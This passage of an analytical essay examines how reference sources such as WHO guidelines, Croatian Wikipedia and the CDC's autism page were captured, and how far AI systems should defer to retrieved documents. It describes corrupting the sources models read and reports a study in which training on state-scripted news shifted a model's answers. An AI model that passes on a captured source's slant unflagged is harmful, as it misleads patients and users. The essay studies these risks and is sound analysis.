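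Clark and Rogers's second example is weaker. The 2012 guidelines set no maximum dose of strong opioids for children, and they objected that fatal overdoses rise steeply in patients on more than the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day, but those patients were adults. Doctors who treat dying people had long taught that the right dose is whatever controls the pain without intolerable side effects, so a committee with no ties to industry might also have set no maximum.

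The WHO withdrew both documents within a month. Its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) cited "perceived conflicts of interest declared by certain experts" and said that some of the advice no longer reflected the evidence, but didn't say that Purdue had influenced the text. Palliative-care organisations called the allegations false in IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019). They insisted that no company had initiated, funded or influenced the guidelines, and complained that the congressional staff had never contacted them. They weren't neutral either, since some had helped to develop the documents.

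Capture is possible here, but the public evidence does not prove it. It would help to compare the drafts with the research available at the time, and to check whether the experts with industry ties pushed for different wording from the rest. Money that reached the authors is a reason to investigate, but to meet the definition of capture it must also have changed the text.

### Croatian Wikipedia

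People can capture a corpus without money. Volunteers write and run Wikipedia, and each language edition elects administrators who can delete pages and block other editors. In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia*, an outside expert's assessment of that edition. The assessment concluded that a group of administrators and editors had held "undue de-facto control" from at least 2011 to 2020 and had intentionally distorted articles.

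The group favoured a far-right account of Croatian history. For years the edition described Jasenovac as a collection and labour camp, although the wartime Ustaše regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma there. Editors who tried to correct such articles had their changes reversed and sometimes their accounts blocked. Some members of the group reportedly ran extra accounts to win votes. Croatian newspapers covered the problem in 2013, and the education minister told pupils not to use the site. But the wider community of Wikimedia volunteers did not ban the most prominent administrator until November 2020, and others lost their powers in the following months.

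This fits the definition better than the WHO case does. Readers relied on the edition for a neutral account, and the administrators used powers they really held to prevent one. They also punished people who pointed out errors, which an honest custodian doesn't usually do, even when it is slow to make corrections.

Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian speakers can largely read each other's languages, but each language has its own Wikipedia, and there is also an older Serbo-Croatian one. The assessment argued that splitting the editors by nation had made capture easier, because each edition had fewer people who were likely to object to a nationalist version of events.

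### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, a page on the CDC's website stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The agency replaced this with a statement that the claim that vaccines don't cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research hadn't ruled out a link with infant vaccines, as CIDRAP News reported in *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The agency also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website.

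CDC officials told reporters that political appointees in the health department had devised the new text and instructed an employee in the acting director's office to post it, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Earlier changes had gone through two of the agency's specialist centres, but this one had not. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, later told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

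The department called the change a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". It argued that studies had not ruled out every possible association between vaccines and autism, and that health agencies had ignored research on biological mechanisms that might connect them. The revised page cited no new research, as AM 920 The Answer's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism* notes.

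The first reason is partly correct, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is too small to detect. But researchers in seven countries have carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people without finding a link. *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) cites one of the largest, a 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children. It compared children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with those who hadn't, and the confidence interval for the vaccinated children's relative risk of autism ran from 15% lower to 2% higher.

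The department might answer that it meant infant vaccines, whereas Danish children get the measles vaccine at 15 months. Another Danish study, published by Niklas Andersson and colleagues in July 2025, addressed part of that gap. It followed about 1.2 million children and found no more autism among those whose early vaccines had contained more aluminium, an ingredient that critics often blame. A tiny or very rare effect remains logically possible, but by that standard the CDC could not call any medicine or food safe.

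A custodian with this evidence and no stake in the answer wouldn't have rewritten the page. Kennedy probably had the legal power to order the change, so this is a case of capture rather than tampering. Voters chose a president who had promised him a role in health policy, which is a good argument for letting him set research priorities, but the election added no evidence on autism.

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. A note at the bottom said this was because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the senator whose support had helped Kennedy win confirmation. A retrieval system could return either the heading or the new text without the other, and a model could accurately report whichever it received.

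Kennedy's department did not change most of the CDC's information on autism, and a researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back* considered the unchanged information accurate and helpful. The altered page stayed up for months. C0RI0LANUS (2026) shared it on a link-sharing forum in July 2026 under the title *CDC Website Updated with Vaccines-Autism Claim*, apparently with the new wording still in place.

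Few Americans held firm views that would have protected them from a change in the official position. KFF, a health research organisation, polled adults seven months before the CDC changed its website. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* reports that 63% had heard the false claim that researchers had proved the measles vaccine causes autism. Fewer than 5% thought the claim definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false".

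### The vaccine committee and the childhood schedule

Kennedy had already dismissed all 17 voting members of ACIP in June 2025 and appointed his own. He justified this by saying that the old committee was captured and plagued by conflicts of interest. He had little support for this claim. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of members who declared a conflict in a given year had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, so his complaint was much weaker than it would have been in 2000.

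The new members voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on Covid vaccines. Then, on 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. The new schedule followed Denmark's. Geigner (2026), in *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark’s Vaccination Schedules*, objects that Kennedy made the change outside the normal process, apparently without consulting his own committee.

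A shorter schedule isn't by itself a sign of capture. Which vaccines a country recommends depends on its disease rates, its budget and how easily people can see a doctor, and Denmark's experts chose a short list in good faith. Denmark also has universal free healthcare, as Geigner points out. An American committee might conceivably have weighed these differences and still dropped a vaccine. Kennedy's critics have a stronger argument when they object that nobody visibly weighed them.

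States and medical societies responded by writing or adopting their own advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had issued a joint schedule with the CDC since 1995, published a separate one in January 2026. By early March, KFF counted 29 states and Washington, D.C., that had announced they would no longer fully follow the CDC schedule.

The Academy and other medical groups also sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the January cut, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. He found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people and had broken a law that requires advisory committees to be balanced. The government appealed only against the ruling on the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals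 court complained that Murphy hadn't explained his legal basis for blocking them. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

As a result, the schedule keeps its earlier contents but has no working committee to update them. ACIP did not meet between March and the October hearing, and it cancelled two meetings. Meanwhile, President Trump has signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. An assistant told to follow "official US advice" on childhood vaccines could therefore find a presidential recommendation, a court-protected CDC schedule and a state schedule that don't all agree.

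### No test of the answers

Nobody appears to have published a test of how AI systems answered questions about vaccines and autism before and after the CDC changed its page. This gap matters because about a third of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the previous year, according to KFF's *Health Information and Trust* (2026).

Two audits tested chatbots' answers on health topics, but neither shows what happens when an official source changes. In HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026), experts rated nearly half of five chatbots' answers on vaccines, cancer and other subjects as problematic, but Nicholas Tiller and colleagues had collected those answers in February 2025, nine months before the rewrite. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored 5,400 answers on vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine)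 to 10 (the scientific consensus) while varying the user's stated views. Grok never refused to answer, but it adapted its answers to the user's views. DeepSeek's answers to moderately sceptical users averaged 8.67. These results show how the user's opinions affect the answer.

A researcher could still run the missing experiment, because copies of the old page survive. The researcher would ask the same model the same question with the old page, the new page, or the new page beside a statement from the Academy, then repeat the trial with an instruction to treat the CDC as authoritative. Jeripity Venkata's experiments suggest that a model told to use only the new page would nearly always repeat it. An assistant that searched the open web would also find thousands of articles calling the page false, but Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government sources, so the CDC's name would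 probably have some influence on its answer.

### Why compulsory deference may attract captors

If AI systems must follow a text, controlling the text becomes more valuable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI systems answer from one corpus, so a single edit can affect most of their users.
2. The edit spreads to those systems without anyone reviewing it on the way.
3. The systems may not dissent from the text, even when they have evidence against it.
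4. Users see the answer but not the change behind it.
5. A captor therefore gains more influence for the same effort, and more people will attempt capture.

Suppose doctors make a certain choice between drugs 200,000 times a month, and a drug company persuades the committee that writes the reference text to slant its recommendation. If doctors follow the text half the time and someone exposes the slant after six months, it affects 600,000 prescriptions. If software applies the text 95% of the time and the slant lasts a year because fewer people question it, it affects 2.28 million, even though the company still has to persuade only one committee.

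AI systems share sources more on some subjects than on others. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined the mental-health treatments that language models recommend, and found that the models cited the FDA in 19.9% of responses and all other national regulators in under 0.1%. They cited the FDA in 45% of responses about procedures and 30% about medication, but only 6% about talking therapies. They rarely mentioned guideline bodies. A citation doesn't prove that the FDA's text determined the answer, but a user in another country would apparently hear about the American regulator far more often than about her own. Compulsion can make sharing much more extensive, as when county governments in China share a model and its knowledge base.

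The second premise is true of some systems and not others. Oak's engineers load lessons into Aila without further cleaning, so a slanted lesson would enter the system unchanged. Many developers, however, copy a corpus only now and then. This delays a custodian's corrections, but it also gives people time to notice a bad edit before it reaches users.

Bans on dissent are less common than the third premise suggests. A Medicare Advantage plan must apply the official coverage rules, and a developer can tell a model to use only its documents, but the FDA's exemption for clinical software requires that the doctor be free to disagree. The fourth premise has better support. Luo and colleagues found that models often adopt a document's error without mentioning it. Most people also ask a question only once, so they have no earlier answer to compare.

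None of the three cases shows anybody capturing a corpus to influence AI systems. The WHO's documents and the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia predate chatbots, and Kennedy had disputed vaccine safety for two decades. So the argument is a prediction about incentives. It seems plausible, since companies have always paid more to influence texts that more people follow, but nobody has measured how much AI systems' deference adds to that incentive.

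### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a central text is easier to audit than scattered opinion. Reporters and scientists noticed the CDC's change within a day and could quote the old and new wording side by side. They had no such document to compare when Purdue promoted OxyContin to American doctors. The company launched the drug in 1996, and for years its sales staff visited doctors one by one and reassured them about addiction. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading marketing only in 2007. If doctors and their software had all worked from one published text, somebody might have challenged the reassurances sooner.

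This is a good reply, but it works best when the capture is crude. The WHO's 2011 guidance stood for eight years, and the group in Croatia kept control for about a decade in full public view. If a slant enters while a committee is drafting, there is no earlier wording to compare the text with. Detecting a capture also doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. The CDC's page apparently stayed up long after everyone who cared about the subject knew what had happened to it.

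Another objection is that capturing a reference source destroys the trust that made it worth controlling. Trust in the CDC fell to its lowest level since the pandemic in the weeks after the January cut, and most states stopped fully following its schedule. But the states could do this because the schedule was advice. If a law had required their doctors' software to apply the CDC's current text, they would have needed a new law or a court order to stop following it. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger argument against compelling deference than against having one widely used text.

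Without an official corpus, AI systems would fall back on built-in knowledge, which powerful institutions can also shape. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how state media affect the text that models learn from. The studies concern training data, so they don't show what happens when a system looks up a captured page.

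In a public collection of Chinese web text that developers use for training, about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the wording. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, so those phrases were probably in their training data.

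To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on different sets of Chinese documents. When questioned in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version with the most training on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web text or unscripted state news also shifted the answers, but less.

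Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on commercial models, so the researchers asked those models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the language of the prompt, and judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers don't regard any one of their six studies as decisive. They repeated three of the studies with newer models.

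A smaller analysis of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries suggests that health agencies can influence models in the same way. So when a model checks a captured document against what it learned in training, the same institution may have helped shape what it learned. The danger is probably greatest in languages with little other text online, where a government or a few determined volunteers can write much of a model's training text.

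### Safeguards and what they cost

Public change logs and archived versions would have helped most with the CDC, where archived copies let anyone see what the department had removed. They would not have revealed the alleged slant in the WHO's guidance, because it was there from the first edition. Wikipedia already logs every edit and keeps every version, but the group in Croatia still lasted ten years because the people who read the log couldn't remove the administrators.

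Storing old versions costs little, but someone has to read them. A developer could hold any large edit for a few days while a specialist checks it. Users would then miss urgent corrections during the delay, such as the withdrawal of a vaccine. An exception for safety warnings would help, but a captor could label its own edit a safety warning. Keeping old versions also conflicts with privacy when a court has withdrawn a judgment to protect a witness.

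Conflict-of-interest rules address commercial capture. Disclosure alone looks weak, since the WHO says the experts had declared the interests that later embarrassed it. Excluding such experts would be stronger, but in a specialised field it could remove many of the people who know the drugs best. Neither rule applies to someone who captures a corpus out of conviction. Kennedy's case also shows that an official can use an accusation of conflict to remove a committee's members, so the rules need a neutral body to apply them.

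Clark and Rogers describe how drug company money reached the guidelines through a professional association. Separating the people who pay for a text from those who edit it would have prevented this, but the WHO would have had to find the money elsewhere. For a government agency, separation means that ministers set budgets and policy but can't rewrite a scientific page. The Department for Education accepted a limit of this kind for Oak's lessons. But voters then lose some control over people they pay for, and a closed group of experts can become hard to remove. The Wikimedia Foundation pays for Wikipedia's servers and leaves the editing to volunteers, a separation about as clean as one could design, but this made it slow to act when the volunteers were the problem.

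Having several custodians worked fairly well in the vaccine dispute, because doctors, states and software developers could use the Academy's schedule instead. But KFF's *Changing COVID-19 Booster Policies and Florida’s Decision to End Vaccine Mandates* reports that some vaccine specialists fear conflicting advice will confuse parents and weaken trust in all health bodies. Duplicate committees also cost money, and a developer that can choose among them may pick the one whose advice suits its customers. A second custodian offers no protection if it relies on the same flawed studies, or if the law recognises only the first.

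Developers could use independent ratings, like ECRI's for clinical guidelines, to decide which custodian to prefer. A rating has to apply to a page or a recommendation to be of much use, because a single score for the CDC's website would be wrong for either its sound pages on autism or the altered one. Rating thousands of pages, and rating them again after each edit, takes a lot of expert time. Popularity measures such as PageRank take less work but would not have detected the change to the CDC's page. Once developers rely on a rater, it becomes worth capturing as well.

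In the United States, the Information Quality Act of 2000 already lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. But a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the Act gives the public no legally enforceable right to have information corrected, and the agency judges the request and hears any appeal itself. So parents who objected to the autism page would have had to complain to the department that had ordered it.

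Powerful people can demand corrections too. In August 2025 Kennedy called on the *Annals of Internal Medicine* to retract Andersson's study of aluminium in vaccines, and the journal refused. If he had held an enforceable right to corrections, the editors might have had to defend the study at length, or might have retracted it to avoid the trouble.

Correction can also come too late and then too abruptly. The WHO left a warning letter from Clark's office unanswered in 2017, then withdrew two guidelines within weeks of the 2019 report. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2019) protests that it did so without consulting doctors, some of whom work in countries with no national rules. WHO (2025), which replaced the guidance on controlled medicines, came out on 1 September 2025, more than six years later. In the meantime, an AI system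 that deleted the old text would have had nothing from the WHO on the subject, and one that kept it might have quoted discredited figures. The WHO could have kept the sound parts available, with a warning on the disputed ones, while it worked on the new edition.

An outside reviewer with a deadline would probably handle complaints better than the custodian does. But somebody has to appoint the reviewer, and in the CDC's case that might well have been the health secretary.

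## How much an AI system should defer

It can take months to correct a bad page, and in the meantime every AI system that answers from it has to do something when a user asks about its subject. Suppose a hospital's assistant retrieves a guideline that recommends drug A, but the model learned in training about a large later trial in which drug B saved more lives. The hospital could choose any of four policies:

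- Follow the source silently: the assistant recommends A and doesn't mention the trial.
- Follow the source and disclose the disagreement: it recommends A and adds that a later trial favoured B.
- Weigh the source against other evidence: it recommends whichever drug the guideline and the trial together favour.
- Decline and refer: it recommends neither drug and sends the doctor to a specialist.

Disclosure has to be specific to be useful. Luo and colleagues also score whether a reader can tell the document's claims from the model's, and whether she could check the disputed claim herself. If the model refuses the task, they score whether it offers a concrete alternative. A line such as "guidance may vary" would presumably score badly on all three counts.

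### The case for strict deference

If an assistant always follows the guideline, a hospital that finds a harmful answer can trace it to a page and complain to the committee that wrote it. If the assistant overrules the guideline, no committee has voted on the advice or published reasons for it, and the developer may not be able to explain it either. This is a strong argument against letting the assistant weigh the guideline against other evidence, but a weak one against letting it disclose disagreement, because an answer that follows the guideline and adds a note is just as easy to trace.

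Strict deference also makes an assistant more predictable. A hospital can test it against the guideline's recommendations before any patient is involved, and can expect much the same answers after the supplier replaces the model. A patient who wants more opioids than the guideline allows can't argue the assistant into an exception. The drawback is that when the guideline is wrong, the assistant repeats the same mistake to everyone.

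Models are also often wrong without showing any doubt. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers fields including health and law. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or an admission of ignorance, when it didn't get a question fully right. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score was 46. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got 22% wrong, which is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get fully right.

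The most useful figure for deciding how much a model should defer is how often it is right when it gives an answer, since a model that says it doesn't know doesn't contradict the guideline. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 was right about 76% of the time when it answered, and Carbon about 93%. The firm had removed the questions that most models could already answer, so both would probably do better on routine medicine. A hospital can also address concerns about overconfidence by choosing a model that rarely guesses.

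### The case for the model's own judgement

A doctor who asks which drug to use usually wants the one that works, and the guideline is a means to that end. The guideline committee may not have met since a relevant trial was published. Raz argued that an authority's judgement should replace one's own, but he assumed that no other relevant information was available, and here the model has some. A model can also catch a misprint in the guideline when no committee member is available.

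The other main argument is that if models check what they retrieve, someone who captures a reference source doesn't automatically control the answer. A model that had learned about the Danish vaccine studies, for example, could have mentioned them to a parent who asked about the CDC's rewritten page on autism.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because the captor may also have shaped the text that the model learned from. Relying on the model's judgement also shifts power to its developer. If a company trains its model to overrule health agencies in some circumstances, its staff decide what those circumstances are, and their decision affects every hospital that uses the model. A company can be captured as easily as a committee, and perhaps less visibly. Disclosure at least lets the user see both answers, so a captor would have to influence both to go unnoticed.

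### The odds that the source is right

How much these arguments matter depends largely on how often the source and the model are right. For a yes-or-no question, let s be the probability that the source is right and m the probability that the model's own answer is right, and assume their errors are independent.

The source is right and the model wrong with probability s(1 − m). The model is right and the source wrong with probability m(1 − s). If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so once they disagree:

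odds that the source is right = s(1 − m) to m(1 − s)

With s = 0.97 and m = 0.90, the odds are 0.097 to 0.027, and the source is right about 78% of the time. If s falls to 0.60 on a captured subject, the odds are 0.06 to 0.36, and the source is right about 14% of the time.

When the two disagree, the source is more likely to be right whenever s is greater than m. With s still at 0.97, a model that is right 76% of the time when it gives a definite answer would be wrong in about 91% of disagreements, and one that is right 93% of the time would be wrong in about 71%. If m reached 0.99, the source would be right in only a quarter of disagreements. Better models therefore weaken the case for deference, unless custodians improve as well.

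The table applies the four policies to 1,000 questions, with m at 0.90 throughout. Under "weigh", the system chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right, so it must have the value of s for the subject. A false alarm is a warning about a source that was right.

| Policy | Sound subject (s = 0.97) | Captured subject (s = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow silently | 30 wrong answers | 400 wrong answers |
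| Follow and disclose | 30 wrong, 27 with a warning; 97 false alarms | 400 wrong, 360 with a warning; 60 false alarms |
| Weigh | 30 wrong answers | 100 wrong answers |
| Decline if they disagree | 3 wrong, 124 questions referred | 40 wrong, 420 questions referred |

On the sound subject, weighing gives the same answers as silent deference, because the source is more likely to be right in every disagreement. Weighing can do better only if something distinguishes the 27 questions on which the model is right from the 97 on which it isn't. Disclosure reduces the number of unflagged errors from 30 to 3, but between three and four of every five warnings are false alarms, and doctors who notice that may stop reading them. Declining is the most accurate policy in both columns if the person who receives the referred question answers it correctly, but a hospital may not have the staff to answer one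 question in eight.

### Shared errors, subjects and harms

The errors aren't really independent, because models learn from many of the same texts that committees read and write. Suppose the source and the model are both wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions instead of 3, while s and m stay at 0.97 and 0.90. They now disagree on 90 questions, and the source is right on 80 of those, or 89%. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence that the source is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the source is right, because the model is now wrong on 20 of the 30 questions the source gets wrong.

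Shared errors do more damage on a captured subject if the model was also trained on the captor's text. Suppose the source's accuracy, s, is 0.60, the model's accuracy, m, has fallen to 0.70, and both are wrong on the same 250 of 1,000 questions. The model then contradicts only 150 of the source's 400 errors. It would have contradicted 360 if the errors were independent and m were still 0.90.

A single value of s for a whole website can mislead as well. If 95% of the questions put to a health agency's site concern subjects on which it is right 98% of the time, and the other 5% concern a captured subject with s = 0.60, the site is right about 96% of the time overall. A system that had only this average would side with the site in every disagreement, including those on the captured subject, where the site would be wrong six times out of seven.

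Estimating s by subject is hard because custodians seldom publish error rates. A developer could look at the grade of evidence behind a recommendation, the age of the page, whether the latest edit went through the usual procedure, and whether other custodians agree. Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these should change the estimate. A hospital could instead log the disagreements between the model and the source and ask specialists to judge a sample. That would directly estimate how often the source is right when the model contradicts it, without assuming that their errors are independent. It would take specialists' time, and the specialists may have learned from the same guideline and so share its errors.

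Even a good estimate of who is right doesn't settle what to do when one mistake is worse than the other. Let p be the probability that the source is right, F the harm of following it when it is wrong, and O the harm of overriding it when it is right. Following the source causes an average harm of (1 − p)F and overriding it causes pO, so following is better only if:

p > F / (F + O)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. But if the guideline gives a higher dose than the model does, and an overdose would be ten times as harmful as an underdose, the threshold is about 91%, so the assistant shouldn't simply follow a source that is 78% likely to be right. If the harm of an underdose is 1, following the guideline has an expected harm of 2.2 and overriding it has an expected harm of 0.8. Calling the pharmacist is better than either if the harm from the delay and from taking up the pharmacist's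 time is less than 0.8 on the same scale.

Luo and colleagues adapted their definition of high stakes from the international framework for medical software. Stakes are high when content reaches a defined audience through a channel with institutional or professional authority, so people treat it as vetted and act on it. They expected a well-behaved model to be more cautious when the stakes were higher, the field was riskier, or the document looked more credible. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came closest to this pattern, but no model matched it fully. Expecting more caution toward credible-looking documents makes sense in an experiment where the conflicting document is always false. In a hospital, however, an official format usually indicates that a document is right, so it should make the model more willing to follow the document.

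### Setting the trust by deployment

Developers have tried to build software that decides when to defer to a source. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) set copies of a model to debate each retrieved passage. One copy defended the passage, a second argued from memory without seeing it, and a third judged the debate. If the judge found the passage reasonable, the system followed it. If not, the system gave the model's own answer if the model's confidence was at least 90%, and abstained if it was lower.

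With GPT-4o, now an old model, the debate raised accuracy on altered passages from 42% to 55% but lowered it on sound ones from 99% to 95%. By a rough calculation, the debate improves overall accuracy only if more than about 28% of the passages are wrong. For the checking procedure that Chen and colleagues tested on Gemini, that share would have to exceed 54%.

In *Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026), Pham and Tran argue that any fixed rule has this problem. They score a system by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and abstaining scores zero. A rule's score changes linearly with the share of documents that are right, so a rule that scores 70 when all are right and −60 when all are wrong scores 5 when half are right. A system that knew this share could switch to the best rule for that share, so it would never do worse than any single rule.

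They test this on a set of questions called GRACE, which shares only its name with the work that defines faithful reasoning steps. The facts come from Wikidata, an open database. Each question appears with four versions of the relevant facts:

1. the correct facts
2. the facts with one needed for the answer missing
3. the facts with the answer replaced by a false one
4. the correct facts with the false ones added

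The question and the model stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the supplied facts. With the Qwen model, methods that followed the document or chose between sources without an explicit rule scored between 64 and 72 when those facts were correct, and between −57 and −74 when they were false.

The size of the disagreement between a document and a model's own answer is a poor guide to how much the system should trust the document, because it doesn't show which of them is wrong. One method, AdaCAD, gives the document more weight as the disagreement grows. When the document was false, AdaCAD gave it an average weight of 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. On 267 questions where the document was false and the model's own answer was right, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt.

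Pham and Tran's own system first has the model write short notes from its own knowledge, once normally and five times with some randomness. Notes that recur are more likely to reflect real knowledge. A small trained network assigns each note a confidence. The model then reports what the document supports and what its own knowledge supports, and a classifier estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right.

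The user also supplies π, the share of documents that are right in this deployment, which plays much the same role as s. The system uses it to adjust the probability of any answer that comes from the document:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit x is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x), and π₀ is 0.25, the share of documents in the classifier's training data that were right. Adding logarithms of odds multiplies the odds. Suppose the classifier gives the document's answer a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user sets π to 0.60, this multiplies the odds by 4.5, making them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If she sets π to 0.97, it multiplies them by 97, and the probability exceeds 98%.

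The system answers if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right, and otherwise abstains. The threshold is 50% because the scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If it subtracted nine times as much, the threshold would be 90%.

With π at 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best competing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. Its lead with Qwen was about 26 points when a tenth or a quarter of the documents were correct and 21 when half were. The lead disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, where following the document is already the best policy. Nearly all the documents in a well-kept set of guidelines are correct, so a hospital would gain little from the system on most subjects.

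The researchers also set π to its true value, which a hospital wouldn't know. Many of the errors in GRACE were cruder than those a committee would make. In 101 of the 675 false versions, the false answer was "George Washington", although removing those cases hardly changed the scores.

The system did less well on tests from other sources. On ClashEval, for example, where 89% of the documents contain an altered fact, the Llama version scored −29.1. That was about 11 points better than an ordinary prompt, but a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. The classifier was also overconfident there, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

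On a set of questions about housing statutes, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Pham and Tran explain that the model alone was wrong on 60% of these questions, so it had little knowledge to contribute. Raising π to 0.99 brought the score to 8.8.

### Degrees of deference in American courts

Judges have argued for eighty years about how far to defer to expert bodies. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The federal official in charge of the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that his views didn't bind judges but deserved weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent they were.

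*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) went further and required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The case concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's decision that a factory could count all its equipment as a single source of pollution, so that cuts in one place could offset increases in another. An agency could reverse its reading after an election and still receive this deference.

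The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give an agency's view the weight that *Skidmore* described. If Congress has left a choice to the agency, judges must respect what the agency chooses within the limits Congress set. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that judges lack the agencies' expertise and don't answer to voters, and critics of model judgement could raise the same objection to language models.

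*Skidmore*'s tests are a reasonable starting point for estimating s. The CDC's rewritten page on autism would have received very little weight under those tests, because it abruptly reversed the agency's position and cited no new research. A rule of deferring to the agency's latest reasonable view would at least have led to an argument about what counts as reasonable.

The comparison has limits. These doctrines concern the meaning of statutes, which the majority in *Loper Bright* considered judges' own speciality. Courts still defer a good deal to agencies' findings of fact, and the right dose of a drug is a question of fact. A judge also hears both sides, signs a reasoned opinion and can be reversed on appeal. A model answers in seconds, repeats its judgement to everyone who asks, and may state reasons that didn't produce its answer. Above all, a judge has legal power to overrule an agency,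 while a model may depart from a guideline only as far as its developer and the hospital allow. So *Skidmore* is a better guide to when a model should issue a warning than to when it should overrule the guideline.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sets out how much they should defer. The October 2025 version ranked the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds an application, then instructions from the user (OpenAI, 2025). Quoted text and search results had "no authority" unless someone higher in the ranking delegated it to them.

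The ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, not which facts it accepts. It still affects custodians such as NICE, because under this scheme the model has to follow an instruction in a NICE guideline only if the hospital's developer has told it to follow NICE.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The passages he quotes warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and apply the same caution to developers' instructions. In his summary, the model should warn people about a mistake but let them make it.

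That comes closest to following the source and disclosing the disagreement. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new text also calls for honesty about what the model knows and is uncertain about. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. It is unclear whether a hospital could instruct the model not to mention disagreements. Leaving one out could easily mislead a doctor, even though it isn't a false statement.

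In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified giving developers broad freedom by arguing that those who restrict users too much will lose customers in an open market. This argument is weak for compulsory sources, because a patient doesn't choose her hospital's assistant, and an insurer that must apply official coverage rules can't win customers by ignoring them. The same version committed ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only encouraged outside developers to do the same. Mowshowitz found this group of principles unchanged in 2026.

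Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models starts from similar ranks. Claude should treat an operator, the business that deploys it, much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate purpose. An operator could therefore restrict Claude to NICE's guidelines. But Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

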